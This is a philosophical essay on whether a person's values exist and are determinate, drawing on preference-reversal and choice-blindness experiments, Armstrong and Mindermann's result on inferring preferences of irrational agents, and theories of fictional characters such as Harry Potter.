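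Wentworth and Lorell would do better to point to the rewards she had before the loss. Those rewards still occurred, and they show that her old values did not include parties, just as burning every copy of a novel would not change what had been written in it. Wentworth and Lorell could then say that she failed to restore her old values. They still couldn't say what she values between the loss and using the device, when she has beliefs about her values but no rewards for those beliefs to summarise.

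## Whether a person has exactly one consistent set of values

According to *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*, whether a person's values exist depends on whether her rewards look as though "some consistent valuation" generated them. This leaves open how many consistent valuations fit her rewards. They might be too disorderly for any consistent valuation to describe well. Or several valuations might describe them equally well but disagree about what she values, in which case her rewards wouldn't settle whether she loves solitude or only dislikes crowds.

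If Ana's values are consistent and she ranks a walk above a film and a film above a party, she must also rank a walk above a party, a property called transitivity. Her ranking also shouldn't depend on how someone asks for it. Psychologists and economists have tested both requirements for more than fifty years, but mostly by recording choices, prices and opinions, which are only indirect evidence about rewards. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) points out that working backwards from behaviour recovers a person's preferences, not the rewards that helped to form them.

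### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, offered people pairs of bets with about the same average payoff. In one pair, the safer bet gave a 99 per cent chance of winning $4 and a 1 per cent chance of losing $1. The riskier bet gave a 33 per cent chance of winning $16 and a 67 per cent chance of losing $2. In the first experiment, which involved no real money, 173 male students chose the bet they would rather play from each of six such pairs. After about an hour of other work, they named the lowest price they would sell each bet for.

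Anyone who prefers the safer of two bets should ask a higher price for it. But 127 of the 173 students put a higher price on the riskier bet in every pair where they had chosen the safer one. The opposite reversal, choosing the riskier bet but putting a higher price on the safer one, was rare, and 144 students never made it. Students rated their preference for the safer bet just as strong when they later reversed it (3.10 on a four-point scale) as when they didn't (3.06), so they were not simply indifferent between the bets.

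In another experiment, 14 men played for real money on a roulette wheel. They made each choice and named each price three times, and the experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers before the last round. They still chose the safer bet and priced the riskier one higher in 32 per cent of cases, against 5 per cent for the opposite reversal. Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed one student who had three times chosen a bet with a 35 in 36 chance of winning 400 points. He priced it at 400 points each time, and priced the bet he had rejected at 500, 650 and 550. When asked, he said he was satisfied with his prices and choices.

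If those prices were what the bets were worth to him, he could lose points indefinitely. He would pay 550 points for the riskier bet, swap it for the safer one, which he prefers, and sell that for 400. He would then have no bet and 150 fewer points, and could make the same trades again.

When a person's choice and prices conflict, a ranking of the bets can agree with only one of them. They conflicted in about 46 per cent of cases in the first experiment, so even the best ranking for each student would fit at most 77 per cent of the answers, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing. With real money the limit is about 82 per cent.

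Lichtenstein and Slovic think people use different methods to price bets and to choose between them. To name a price, they start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards, usually not far enough. They have no such starting point when choosing. A further experiment with 49 pairs of bets supports this. The larger the riskier bet's prize was relative to the safer one's, the more people priced the riskier bet higher (a correlation of 0.55), but this ratio was unrelated to which bet they chose (−0.03). The possible losses affected choices but not prices.

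The effect has survived many attempts to remove it. Lichtenstein and Slovic, in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, found it again in Las Vegas, including for bets that lose money on average. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott expected it to disappear or at least shrink under stronger incentives and stricter controls, but it did neither.

### Allowing for noisy choices

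The reversals have two main explanations. A person's preferences might run in a circle, so that she prefers the riskier bet to a certain $5, the $5 to the safer bet, and the safer bet to the riskier one. Her prices and choices would then accurately reflect preferences that no consistent valuation fits. Alternatively, she might rank the options consistently, but having to name a price distorts her answer.

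Loomes and Pogrebna (2015), in *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?*, separated these explanations by inferring how much people valued each bet from their repeated choices between bets and sums of money. Most people did not choose the same way every time, but their choices mostly satisfied a weaker form of transitivity, which requires that someone who usually picks A over B, and B over C, also usually picks A over C. The reversals were as strong as usual when people named prices directly, but they largely disappeared when the values were inferred from choices, and the few that remained were small.

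This is good evidence that most people's choices between such bets come from a fairly consistent ranking. By the compression test, one ranking plus a rule about how people misprice large prizes would probably describe those choices more briefly than two unrelated rankings. But the test doesn't show that the ranking reflects what people value, since someone might always choose the bet with the better chance of winning because that takes less thought.

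The difficulty extends beyond pricing. *Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities* (Imai, Nunnari and colleagues, 2025) combined 812 estimates of people's attitudes to risk from 166 papers. The average results followed familiar patterns, but the results also systematically violated procedure invariance, the requirement that different ways of asking reveal the same preferences. An economist who wants to know how much risk Ana will accept therefore has to decide which way of asking to trust.

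### Arbitrary prices and swapped photographs

In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec asked 55 students to treat the last two digits of their social security numbers as a price in dollars. The students said whether they would buy each of six products at that price, and then stated the most they would pay. For a cordless keyboard, the fifth of students with the highest digits offered $56 on average and the fifth with the lowest offered $16. Nearly all of them still offered more for the keyboard than for a cordless trackball, so they ranked similar products sensibly even though the amounts they offered seemed to depend on an irrelevant number.

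It is uncertain how strong this effect is. In 2012, Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis repeated the procedure and found very weak effects for ordinary goods and none for lotteries. The original result suggests that many people have never worked out what a keyboard is worth in dollars, and that they use any number available when someone asks. Even if it held up, it would not rule out a consistent valuation of products.

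In a 2005 study, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces, asked them to pick the more attractive face in each pair, and sometimes asked them to explain their choice. In a few rounds, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected. People noticed no more than about a quarter of the swaps. When they missed a swap, they readily explained their choice when asked, sometimes mentioning features that only the rejected face had.

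People may care little about strangers' faces, so Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg tested moral opinions instead in *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012). They asked 160 people to rate their agreement with 12 statements about moral principles or current controversies. A hidden strip of paper then reversed the meaning of two statements but left the ratings in place, so someone who had agreed with a claim now seemed to have agreed with its opposite. When the experimenters asked people to explain their answers, 69 per cent missed at least one of the two changes, and many argued fluently for the view they had just rejected.

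These studies count against identifying values with what people say. They count less against the view of Wentworth and Lorell, who expect people to be wrong about their values. A woman could have found the first face more attractive and then misremembered her choice. But Johansson and Hall's group later found that people who had received the wrong face became more likely to choose it the next time. Perhaps their slight preference changed, or perhaps they had none and took their supposed choice as a clue. The experiment can't distinguish these possibilities because it recorded no rewards.

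### Evidence of a more stable order

People are more consistent about broad aims than about bets and photographs. Michele Vecchione, Shalom Schwartz and colleagues (2016) surveyed young Italian adults three times between about 20 and 28 about ten kinds of value, such as security, achievement and concern for others. People who gave a value more importance than their peers did at 20 tended to do so at 28, although the average ratings shifted. This makes it unlikely that people invent such answers on the spot. But the surveys measure people's estimates of their own values, and a person could make the same mistake each time, such as overrating his ambition.

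Neuroscientists have looked for a common scale on which the brain compares different goods. Oscar Bartra, Joseph McGuire and Joseph Kable (2013) combined 206 brain-imaging studies and found that activity in two regions, the ventral striatum and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, rises with how much people value what they are offered or receive, whether money or something else, such as food. A common scale would make consistent valuation easier, but wouldn't guarantee it, because a person could still value the same thing differently each time they are asked.

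An experiment on monkeys comes closest to testing reward signals themselves. Armin Lak, William Stauffer and Wolfram Schultz (2014) let monkeys choose between foods and drinks that differed in type, amount and risk. The monkeys' choices were transitive, and the responses of individual dopamine neurons followed the ranking those choices implied, so in this case a single valuation summarised both. But the options were few and familiar, and nobody has run a comparable test on a person's friendships, work and moral commitments.

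So a consistent valuation probably fits people moderately well where they have practice choosing, and less well where a question is new to them or involves comparing unfamiliar things. Wentworth and Lorell can accept this because they treat existence as a matter of degree. On their view, Ana's ranking of walks and parties would be more real than her ranking of a cleaner river against a lower tax bill.

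### Three accounts of a tea drinker

Even perfectly regular behaviour might not reveal a unique set of values. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, imagine an observer who already knows what a person would do in every situation. They call this complete list of responses her policy, π. The observer wants to split it into two parts. One is a reward function R, which here means her goal and not a signal in her brain. The other is a planner p, which turns any goal into behaviour and contains all her reasoning, habits and biases. A pair fits if

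p(R) = π

Their first theorem is that for any policy and any goal, some planner produces that policy when given that goal. The proof takes one line, because the planner can ignore the goal and always produce that policy.

Take a woman who picks tea whenever a café offers her tea or coffee. At least three accounts fit.

| Account | Value of tea | Value of coffee | Her way of choosing |
|---|---|---|---|
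| Rational and fond of tea | 1 | 0 | Pick the drink with the higher value |
| Perverse and fond of coffee | −1 | 0 | Pick the drink with the lower value |
| Acting by reflex, with no preference | 0 | 0 | Pick tea, whatever the values |

All three accounts predict that she will order tea tomorrow. An observer could hand her a coffee and see whether she grimaces, but grimacing is also behaviour, and he can extend each account to cover it. For example, someone perverse enough to order the drink she likes less might also grimace at the one she likes more.

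Other ambiguities about goals are less serious. If a person prefers tea to coffee, we could give tea a value of 11 and coffee 10, or choose other numbers that put tea higher, and still describe the same preference. Some doubts disappear when we watch a rational person in enough different settings. Armstrong and Mindermann's ambiguity remains even though the observer already knows what the person would do in every setting.

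It also matters for anyone who wants to help her. If the observer allows every planner, then whatever he does for her, she might have a goal for which his policy is at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake. For example, bringing her tea would be a disservice if she were the perverse coffee lover.

### Why the simplest account doesn't settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest account doesn't help identify a person's values. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the account.

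If an account fits, running its planner on its goal reproduces the person's behaviour, so the account can't be much shorter than the shortest program for that behaviour. We can turn that program into any of the three accounts in the table with a little extra code. To describe someone as perfectly rational, for instance, we give a value of 1 to whatever she does in each situation and 0 to everything else. The three accounts are therefore always among the shortest that fit, however complicated the person is.

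A second result is that if a planner p and a goal R fit a person's behavior, the reversed planner and reversed goal fit it too, because the two reversals cancel out. Reversing both takes only a few extra symbols, so a sensible account of someone's goals is about as simple as one in which she wants exactly the opposite and always fails to get it.

Both results require a reasonable programming language, meaning one that can express these operations briefly. When we compress Ana's rewards, the choice of language matters less as the record grows, but that doesn't happen here because the rival accounts predict exactly the same behaviour. A longer record adds the same number of bits to each account, so the difference between them never exceeds the few symbols it takes to reverse a goal and a planner.

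In the simple café case, the sensible account is one of the short ones, but this changes when the woman has a bias. Suppose she orders coffee whenever a poster by the till advertises it. Most of us would say she prefers tea and the poster sways her. On the perfectly rational account, she values tea when there is no poster and coffee when there is one, so she never makes a mistake. On the reflex account, she values neither drink.

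Armstrong and Mindermann think that for real people, the account we would find sensible is longer than these rivals. They call this a conjecture and give arguments for it but no proof. A sensible account has to include the size of each bias, such as how much an irrelevant number changes what someone would pay for chocolate, and explain why it changes what she would pay for wine by less. People also disagree about what counts as a bias. Americans and Indians have explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and the order of the questions can change how a person describes her own values. A sensible account therefore seems to contain information about whoever is judging as well as about the person being judged.

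The conjecture could be false. If people's brains contain goals and a separate process for pursuing them, the shortest program for their behaviour might use the same division. The sensible account would then be about as short as the others, but the observer would still need a reason other than length to choose it.

### When the way of choosing is known

Assuming a particular planner removes most of the difficulty. Economists often assume that people choose better options more often but not always. In one standard version, the probability that the woman picks tea depends on the difference in value between tea and coffee:

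P(tea) = e^(value of tea) / (e^(value of tea) + e^(value of coffee))

If a person values tea at 1 and the alternative at 0, she picks tea about 73 per cent of the time. Values of 11 and 10 give the same result, so her choices reveal only the difference between the two values. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that when choices have later consequences, researchers can recover the remaining values if they assume a value for one option in each situation and assume that the person's beliefs about what will happen next are accurate. Either assumption can be wrong. Someone who always leaves home late may dislike waiting at the station, or may underestimate how long the walk takes.

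Impatience can also make a person's goals hard to infer from their behaviour. Many people would take £100 today over £110 tomorrow, but would rather wait 31 days for £110 than 30 days for £100. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, prove that when people discount the future this way, their behaviour generally doesn't reveal enough about their goals to identify the best course of action for them. The result applies to a kind of impatience that behavioural scientists think is common, and it doesn't depend on perverse planners or reflexes.

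### Two interpreters who disagree about Ella

Armstrong and Mindermann's rival accounts never disagree about what a person will do, but Dennett describes a case in which two accounts sometimes do. Brown and Jones, who bet on dots in his earlier example, now bet on the behaviour of a woman called Ella, each using his own theory of her beliefs and desires. Their predictions usually agree. When they differ, sometimes Brown wins and sometimes Jones does, and over many years both do equally well. Neither can find a pattern in his losses that would let him improve.

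Two interpreters can disagree about serious matters. Brown might predict that Ella will kill herself, and Jones that she won't. If Brown turns out to be right, Dennett denies it follows that Brown understood her better. Jones can treat his failed prediction as noise, just as Brown did when he expected Ella to order the steak and she ordered the lobster. Dennett allows that evidence can refute a bad interpretation. But he thinks that two good ones could differ on crucial cases and that "no deeper fact of the matter" would make one of them the correct description of her real beliefs.

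The philosopher Donald Davidson compared such differences to the one between Fahrenheit and Celsius, which use different numbers for the same temperature. Dennett replied that Brown and Jones make different predictions, which users of the two scales never do.

The compression test supports Dennett only in part. Suppose Brown and Jones each have a valuation that takes 100 bits to state and correctly predicts 900 of Ella's 1,000 rewards. They disagree about 100 rewards, and each correctly predicts 50 of those. They agree about the other 900, and both get 50 of those wrong. The earlier method gives each valuation a total of 569 bits, so the test doesn't favor either one.

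We could also state both valuations, which takes 200 bits. We would then know where errors are likely, because predictions are right 94 per cent of the time when the valuations agree and no better than chance when they disagree. Describing the rewards then takes about 379 bits, for a total of 579, slightly more than with one valuation. With 10,000 rewards in the same proportions, though, the total is about 4,790 bits with one valuation and about 3,986 with both.

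The tie between Brown's and Jones's interpretations of Ella doesn't last over a long record, because the best description then uses both and makes no firm prediction where they conflict. Neither man is right about her. On this evidence, her values are fairly definite where the two interpretations agree and unsettled where they don't, unless someone finds a third valuation that predicts the disputed cases.

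### Whether rewards do better than behaviour

Wentworth and Lorell use rewards as their data, not behaviour, so they don't need a planner to connect values with evidence. But they allow that rewards can be corrupted, and corruption can play the same role. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, the reward that an agent observes in a situation *s* is

observed reward(*s*) = C(*s*, true reward(*s*))

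where C describes what happens to the signal on the way. All rewards lie between 0 and 1. If we replace every true reward *x* with 1 − *x*, and also replace C with a process that first turns its input upside down, the two changes cancel and the observed rewards stay the same.

Suppose the tea drinker's brain gives tea a reward of 0.9 and coffee 0.2. This signal may accurately reflect her values. It may also be reversed, so that she values tea at 0.1 and coffee at 0.8. Or she may value neither, and the numbers may come from a process unrelated to her values. These are the same three accounts as before, with a faulty signal in place of a faulty planner.

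Wentworth and Lorell answer the second account by saying that a person's values are whatever her reward signals depict, so a signal that was backwards throughout her life would depict different values. But they can't use this reply for every reward, because they also say that a drug rush misrepresents what the user values. They therefore need a way to identify which rewards are wrong.

A limit on how many situations can be corrupt would help, and the paper on corrupted rewards considers agents that know such a limit. A low limit rules out an upside-down signal, which would be wrong nearly everywhere. The compression test can do something similar if each reward counted as faulty adds bits to an account's length. But neither rule identifies which few rewards are faulty, so the diner's disgust at insects could still be either a reflex or part of what she values.

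The same kind of limit would let us infer values from behaviour. If we assume that people usually do what serves their goals, we can rule out the perverse coffee lover. So being a different kind of data doesn't exempt rewards from the theorem. Rewards have an advantage only if reward signals misrepresent values less often than behaviour does. That may well be true, but nobody has shown it.

### Adding assumptions or accepting gaps

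Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that people's goals are unknowable. We constantly judge what others want and when they are being irrational, and we often agree. They infer that we share "normative assumptions", which don't come from observing behaviour. For example, we assume that a man who curses after dropping a plate didn't mean to drop it.

If such assumptions are only habits of judgement, what a person values depends partly on who is judging her. One might instead justify them by appealing to evolution, since a brain that worked out the best option and then chose the worst would not have survived long. Armstrong and Mindermann consider the related idea that many apparent mistakes were good uses of limited brainpower in the environments where our ancestors lived. They object that this idea would be extremely hard to apply, and that it assumes people's goals are roughly the same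 as evolution's, which they reject. These objections are weaker against the modest claim that people are not perverse in everything they do.

Looking inside the agent may also help. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice holds a strong hand at poker, but Bob has been betting as though his is stronger. She might stay in the game because she wants his money and trusts the odds, which favour her, or because she wants to flatter him by losing and trusts his confident manner, which suggests that she will lose. The two goals are opposites in this hand but lead to the same action. If Alice were a computer program, we could read the code to see whether it estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. But we would need to be sure that the part labelled as an estimate of winning really was one, and human brains don't have such labels.

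Some ambiguity about a person's values will probably remain. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that removing it completely will never be realistic, "except possibly in very narrow domains". This limits what observers can find out, but there could still be a hidden fact about what the person values, as there is about Alice. A person's values are indeterminate only if no further fact about her would settle what they are.

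A person could still be wrong about her values if they were indeterminate in this way. If every good account of Ana ranks a quiet walk above a crowded party, she is wrong to think she prefers the party, even if the accounts disagree about whether she values solitude or silence. The woman who found her new pursuit dull was probably mistaken in this way, since it is hard to give a good account of her on which she liked it.

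Suppose a man attributes his years of striving for a goal to a social script. On one account he valued the goal, and on another he valued the approval it brought. If both accounts fit his rewards equally well and nothing else about him favours either, he can't have discovered that the goal was never his own. He can decide to stop pursuing it, and from then on his rewards may fit one account better.

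## What fictional characters are, and how far values resemble them

Novels also leave some questions without answers. Arthur Conan Doyle never wrote whether Sherlock Holmes had a mole on his left shoulder, and no research could settle it. So if some questions about what Ana values have no answer, that doesn't make her values any less like a fictional character. But the comparison helps only if we know what fictional characters are, and philosophers disagree about that. Some think Harry Potter is a boy who could have existed, others that he is an object that doesn't exist, and others that he is an abstract thing J. K. Rowling made. Still others think there is no Harry Potter, only a game of make-believe.

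### Truths in a story and truths about it

"Harry is a wizard" and "Rowling invented Harry" both seem true, but they are hard to combine. If Harry was born to James and Lily Potter, it seems that a novelist didn't invent him. The usual solution is to read "Harry is a wizard" as short for "According to the novels, Harry is a wizard." "Rowling invented Harry" is a truth about the story, and it would be false if read the same way, because according to the novels nobody invented him.

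In *Fictional Entities*, the philosopher Amie Thomasson (2009) distinguishes two further kinds of talk, the sentences in the novels themselves and denials such as "Harry Potter doesn't exist." She thinks theories of fiction differ largely because each starts from one kind of talk and then has trouble with the rest.

We could read "Ana values solitude" as a report of the same kind: "According to Ana's rewards, solitude is good." This explains why a sadist can value cruelty although cruelty is bad, since the report describes only how his rewards present cruelty. "Ana's values changed when she had children" would then be a remark about the story, meaning how her rewards present things. But such reports can be true even if the names in them refer to nothing. "According to Greek myth, Apollo is young" is true although there is no Apollo. So the truth of "Ana values solitude" wouldn't show that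 her values exist.

The comparison is also slightly off. The novels are about Harry, but Ana's rewards seem to be about walks and parties, not about her values. Her values are perhaps more like the snobbery of a narrator, which the text never mentions but readers can infer from the people he praises.

### A boy who could have existed

Possibilists hold that Harry does not exist in the actual world but exists in other possible worlds, where the events of the novels happen. This lets them say both that there is no Harry and that being a wizard is part of what he is like. Saul Kripke suggested something similar about Holmes in 1963 but had rejected it by 1972.

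Many possible boys fit everything in Rowling's novels but differ in details she never mentions, such as their blood type or the names of their great-grandmothers. Kripke objected that nothing makes one of them Harry rather than another, and concluded that none of them is. Even a perfect and unique match would not be enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fictional Entities* (2018) illustrates this with Excalibur, King Arthur's sword. If someone dug up a sword that matched the legend by coincidence, it would not be Excalibur, and it is hard to see why a merely possible sword that matched would be Excalibur either.

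Possibilists have answers to the objection that many possible detectives match the Holmes stories. David Lewis could count every matching detective as Holmes, because people in each detective's world know him through the same stories, told there as fact. Graham Priest says that an author picks out one possible person by imagining him. Critics ask how anyone could pick out one candidate by thought alone when nothing in the thought distinguishes him from the others.

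If Harry is a possible boy, then saying that Ana's values are real in the same way means that in some possible world a single valuation produced all her rewards. The person who defended Wentworth and Lorell by imagining a program that stores a temperature was describing such a world. Kripke's question applies here, because one program could store a love of solitude and another a love of silence, and both could produce the rewards Ana has had.

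It is also unclear why events in another world should matter in this one. In the encyclopedia's example, Stalin devotes his life to rescuing migrants at sea in some possible worlds, but this does not make him admirable. Likewise, a possible Ana's love of solitude would not explain why the actual Ana books a month in a cabin. A reader of *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* raised a related worry. If a person's values are what she would have wanted had she known all the consequences, they concern a hypothetical world, and it is hard to see what could make a claim about that world true.

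### An object that doesn't exist

The Austrian philosopher Alexius Meinong held that every thought is about something. Someone who thinks about a golden mountain is thinking about something, even though no such mountain exists. He concluded that some objects don't exist but still have the properties we describe them as having, so the golden mountain is golden. By the same reasoning, Harry really is a wizard, although he doesn't exist. Wentworth and Lorell come close to this view when they write that the symbols in the novels represent "a thing" that isn't out in the real world.

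Bertrand Russell objected that if we describe a golden mountain that exists, Meinong's principle gives it every property in the description, including existence, yet there is no such mountain. Meinong's successors avoid this problem in two ways. Terence Parsons separates ordinary properties, such as being golden, from special ones, such as existing, and applies the principle only to the ordinary ones. Edward Zalta distinguishes two ways of having a property. Harry has the property of being a wizard roughly as a job description has the requirement of speaking French, which it includes but does not itself meet.

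Even with these repairs, there are too many Meinongian objects. The encyclopedia lists some properties at random: weighing more than ten kilograms, bearing the name Oscar, loving garden gloves and being devoted to the number 17. If every collection of properties has an object, then Oscar is as good an object as Harry, though nobody has told a story about him. In the same way, every valuation we could describe would already be there, including one that ranks parties by the number of vowels in the host's name. We could then use the compression test to learn which of these valuations, if any, Ana's rewards depict, but no longer to learn whether her values were there to be found.

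Meinongians also have trouble with a story by Jorge Luis Borges in which Pierre Menard writes a text that matches *Don Quixote* word for word. Suppose Menard had never heard of Cervantes. Most people would say the two men invented two characters, but the characters have exactly the same properties, so Meinongians should count only one object. This result is welcome for values. If two strangers rank everything the same way, we say they have the same values rather than two matching sets.

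### Something that Rowling made

Thomasson thinks that Harry exists and that Rowling created him. He is an abstract object, like a law or a symphony. He has no location, but he came into existence at a particular time and will last only as long as the stories survive in copies or memories. Kripke defended a similar view in lectures in 1973. Peter van Inwagen holds that characters exist as objects that literary critics study, but he takes no position on whether authors create them.

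The main argument for this view, called artefactualism, is that it takes truths about stories literally, such as that Rowling invented Harry and that Hamlet is over 400 years old. Critics also reason about characters as they do about other things. If later novelists modelled their heroes' servants on Sancho Panza, then some characters are models for others. Van Inwagen argues that people who accept such conclusions should accept that there are characters.

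Artefactualism also has drawbacks. Artefactualists take Harry Potter to be an abstract object, which can't cast spells, so they have to say he is a wizard only according to the novels. And since they hold that he exists, they have to reinterpret "Harry Potter doesn't exist", for instance as a denial that there is any such person.

The hardest question for artefactualists is how authors create characters. Salis (2013) explains in *Fictional Entities* that a novelist only pretends to refer to a person. The pretence produces no person, and it is unclear why it should produce an abstract object instead. Artefactualists point to marriages and promises, which people also bring about by using words. Salis replies that people who marry or make promises use their words seriously, unlike novelists. She adds that marriages may not be extra objects anyway. Van Inwagen himself suspects that when someone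 promises to teach Alice to drive, nothing new comes into existence, and the promiser merely acquires a new property.

On this view, if values are like Harry, Ana's values literally exist. They began when her rewards did and depend on them, but they might outlast the rewards, since characters can survive in memory. That would favour the reader who thought a person could lose all her reward signals and still have values. But the created object would not itself value anything. It would value solitude only "according to Ana's rewards", just as Harry is a wizard only according to the novels.

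### No Harry at all

Children sometimes play that the carpet is the sea. A child who steps on it is in the water, even if she insists she isn't, because the position of her feet decides what is true in the game. Kendall Walton calls an object that works like this a prop, and he thinks a novel is one too. In his view, readers pretend its sentences are true, and "Harry is a wizard" is a correct move in their game, but the sentence doesn't describe any boy, possible or abstract.

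Pretence theorists point out that we often seem to talk about things without believing in them. Someone who says "That little green man is just a trick of the light" is not claiming that a little green man exists and is a trick of the light. Anthony Everett adds that if characters were real, they would inherit absurdities from their stories. Benjamin Schnieder and Tatjana von Solodkoff illustrate his argument with a nursery rhyme about Bahrooh and Bahraah in which nothing determines whether they are one man or two. If characters exist, it seems that nothing determines whether Bahrooh and Bahraah are one character or two, and most philosophers think that makes no sense. Some philosophers who believe that characters exist reply that only our words are indefinite, not the characters themselves.

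Thomasson objects that Walton has to find pretence even where speakers mean to step outside it. Someone who says that Rowling invented Harry is stating a fact about literature. Walton says that the speaker is playing another, unofficial game in which there are two kinds of people, real and fictional, but this seems contrived.

If Walton and Everett are right, the comparison with Harry Potter supports the sceptic, because saying that values are real in the way Harry is would mean that they aren't real. Pretence theorists can agree with nearly everything Wentworth and Lorell say about the squirgle and Harry, including that the *concepts* of them help people compress and predict what they see and read. But pretence theorists deny that either concept refers to anything. They reject the step from a compact description to an existing thing, so the example of Harry can't support that step unless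 pretence theory is wrong. Wentworth and Lorell don't discuss pretence theory.

A sceptic who denies that there is anything to be right or wrong about needs a stronger argument than pretence theory. A reader who says that Holmes drove a white Plymouth is mistaken, because the stories rule it out. Ana's rewards could rule out "Ana loves crowds" in the same way. So the woman who found her new pursuit dull could have been wrong about what her rewards support, even if her values don't exist.

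Pretence also describes Ana poorly, because readers of novels know that they are pretending, whereas Ana means what she says about solitude. A commenter on the essay partly explained this by suggesting that whatever helps us predict our sensations seems to us to correspond to something, whether or not it does. A sceptic could instead follow Mark Sainsbury, who treats "Harry" as a name that refers to nothing, so that "Harry is a wizard" is strictly false while "According to the novels, Harry is a wizard" is true. The sceptic could treat "Ana's values" similarly, without claiming that Ana is pretending.

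### Seven features of a character

Voltolini, in *A Suitable Metaphysics for Fictional Entities*, lists seven intuitions that a theory of characters should respect. He asks what characters would be if there were any, so pretence theory is not a candidate. The table gives his examples and his verdicts on the three other accounts, along with an assessment of whether each feature holds of a person's values.

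| Feature | Example | Accounts that clearly respect it | Ana's values |
|---|---|---|---|
| They don't exist | There is no such mouse as Mickey Mouse | All three | Disputed |
| Nothing can act on them | No spectator can stop Tosca from jumping | All three | Apparently not so |
| They are incomplete | Nothing settles whether Holmes has a mole | Non-existent objects, created objects | Probably so |
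| Someone created them | Without Collodi there would be no Pinocchio | Created objects | They had a beginning, but nobody invented them |
| They actually have the properties in the story | Holmes is a detective | Non-existent objects | So, if she has values at all |
| Evidence can't overturn those properties | Holmes can't turn out to be an impostor | Non-existent objects | Not so |
| They have those properties necessarily | Holmes could not have been a racing driver | Non-existent objects | So of a valuation, not of Ana |

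The first row gives Wentworth and Lorell little support. Almost everyone agrees that Harry doesn't exist, at least as a boy of flesh and blood, and a historian who learns that King Arthur is a legend stops looking for him. People aren't similarly convinced that their values don't exist. The essay claims that values are not things in the physical world, so the resemblance can't also be evidence for that claim.

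Values resemble fictional characters causally more than they first appear to. Characters seem able to affect people. Some readers are said to have killed themselves after reading Goethe's *The Sorrows of Young Werther*. But nobody can affect a character directly. In Stephen King's *Misery*, a fan who wants to save her favourite heroine has to stop the novelist from publishing the story in which the heroine dies. If Ana's values are whatever her rewards depict, her friends likewise can change them only through her rewards. It is harder to see how something fictional could make Ana book the cabin.

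Values and fictional characters can both be incomplete, though this similarity is perhaps smaller than it seems. Ana may never have had an experience that separates solitude from silence. But she can spend an afternoon alone in a noisy house and see how she likes it, whereas Doyle will write nothing more about Holmes. If she would have hated that afternoon no matter when in her life it happened, her values had no gap on this point and she only lacked evidence of them.

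The question of whether Ana's values could have been different is ambiguous. She could easily have valued crowds, but a valuation that puts crowds first is a different valuation from one that puts solitude first. Voltolini applies the corresponding point about characters so strictly that if Doyle had given Holmes's address as 221c Baker Street instead of 221b, he would have written about a different character. On this view, even sequels introduce new characters. Matteo Maria Boiardo and Ludovico Ariosto each wrote about the knight Orlando, and Voltolini counts two Orlandos, related much as the Western Roman Empire and the Holy Roman Empire are.

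Many people find it hard to believe that a changed Orlando is a second character, but Wentworth and Lorell likewise count two squirgles when the one on the screen changes. On this view, when Ana's values change, one valuation stops fitting her rewards and another begins to fit, so only Ana has to persist through the change.

### Who can be wrong about Harry

Voltolini thinks that ordinary evidence can't overturn what we say about a character. Police could discover that a real detective was an impostor, but only a more authoritative version of Doyle's stories could show that about Holmes. The author decides what is true of a character, but readers can still get it wrong. Critics of Alessandro Manzoni's *The Betrothed* disagree about whether the nun Gertrude had a sexual relationship with Egidio, and if the book settles the question, some of them must have misread it.

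While Rowling is inventing Harry, she can't be mistaken about him. If she decides that his eyes are green, they are green, because there was no earlier fact for her to get wrong. Authors can make mistakes afterwards, as Doyle did when he put Dr Watson's war wound in his shoulder in one novel and in his leg in another. An author's private plans may not determine what is true of a character. The philosopher Stuart Brock imagines that Doyle meant Holmes and Watson to be the same man but died before writing the story that revealed it. The two would presumably still be different characters.

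If Ana invented her values as an author invents a character, her sincere belief that she loves parties would make it true. But people do misjudge their values, so Ana must be more like a reader. This fits Wentworth and Lorell's picture, in which the reward system supplies the text and the rest of the mind interprets it. Still, people sometimes seem to write their values as well, as when a man first considers having children and makes up his mind.

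The commenter who imagined a person programming her own rewards asked whether there is anything to learn about the squirgle "if you made the video of it". There can be, because writing the code is not the same as choosing every detail of the picture. A programmer may run her code and find a scratch she never planned. Similarly, someone who programmed herself to enjoy puzzles might be surprised to find that she hates crosswords. She can be ignorant of what she has made, whereas Rowling can't be ignorant of the colour of Harry's eyes when she is the one deciding it.

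A more serious difference is that a novel can hardly be wrong about its own characters. If Harry has green eyes in the text, there is no other Harry whose eyes might be brown. But Wentworth and Lorell say that a reward can misrepresent a person's values, as a drug rush does. The closest equivalent in a book is a misprint, which readers can often spot because it clashes with everything around it. A single drug rush may stand out in the same way. But if a printer gives Harry brown eyes on every page, readers can discover the error only by consulting the manuscript or the author. Ana has nothing like a manuscript to consult, so if a reward has misled her all her life, the analogy doesn't explain what makes it misleading.

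### Stories without an author

This makes the objection about authors more pressing. The reader who raised it could not see how a character could recur across so many books unless a writer had put it there. The reader traced a machine's reward signals to the people who wrote its code, and a person's to evolution. The reply was again that what evolution "intended" doesn't matter.

Brock's example supports part of this reply. If Doyle's secret plan does not make Holmes and Watson one man, then an author's intention does not settle everything about a character. But Doyle was at least telling a story, whereas evolution had no intentions and wasn't pretending anything. The example therefore doesn't show that something can be a text when nobody meant anything by it.

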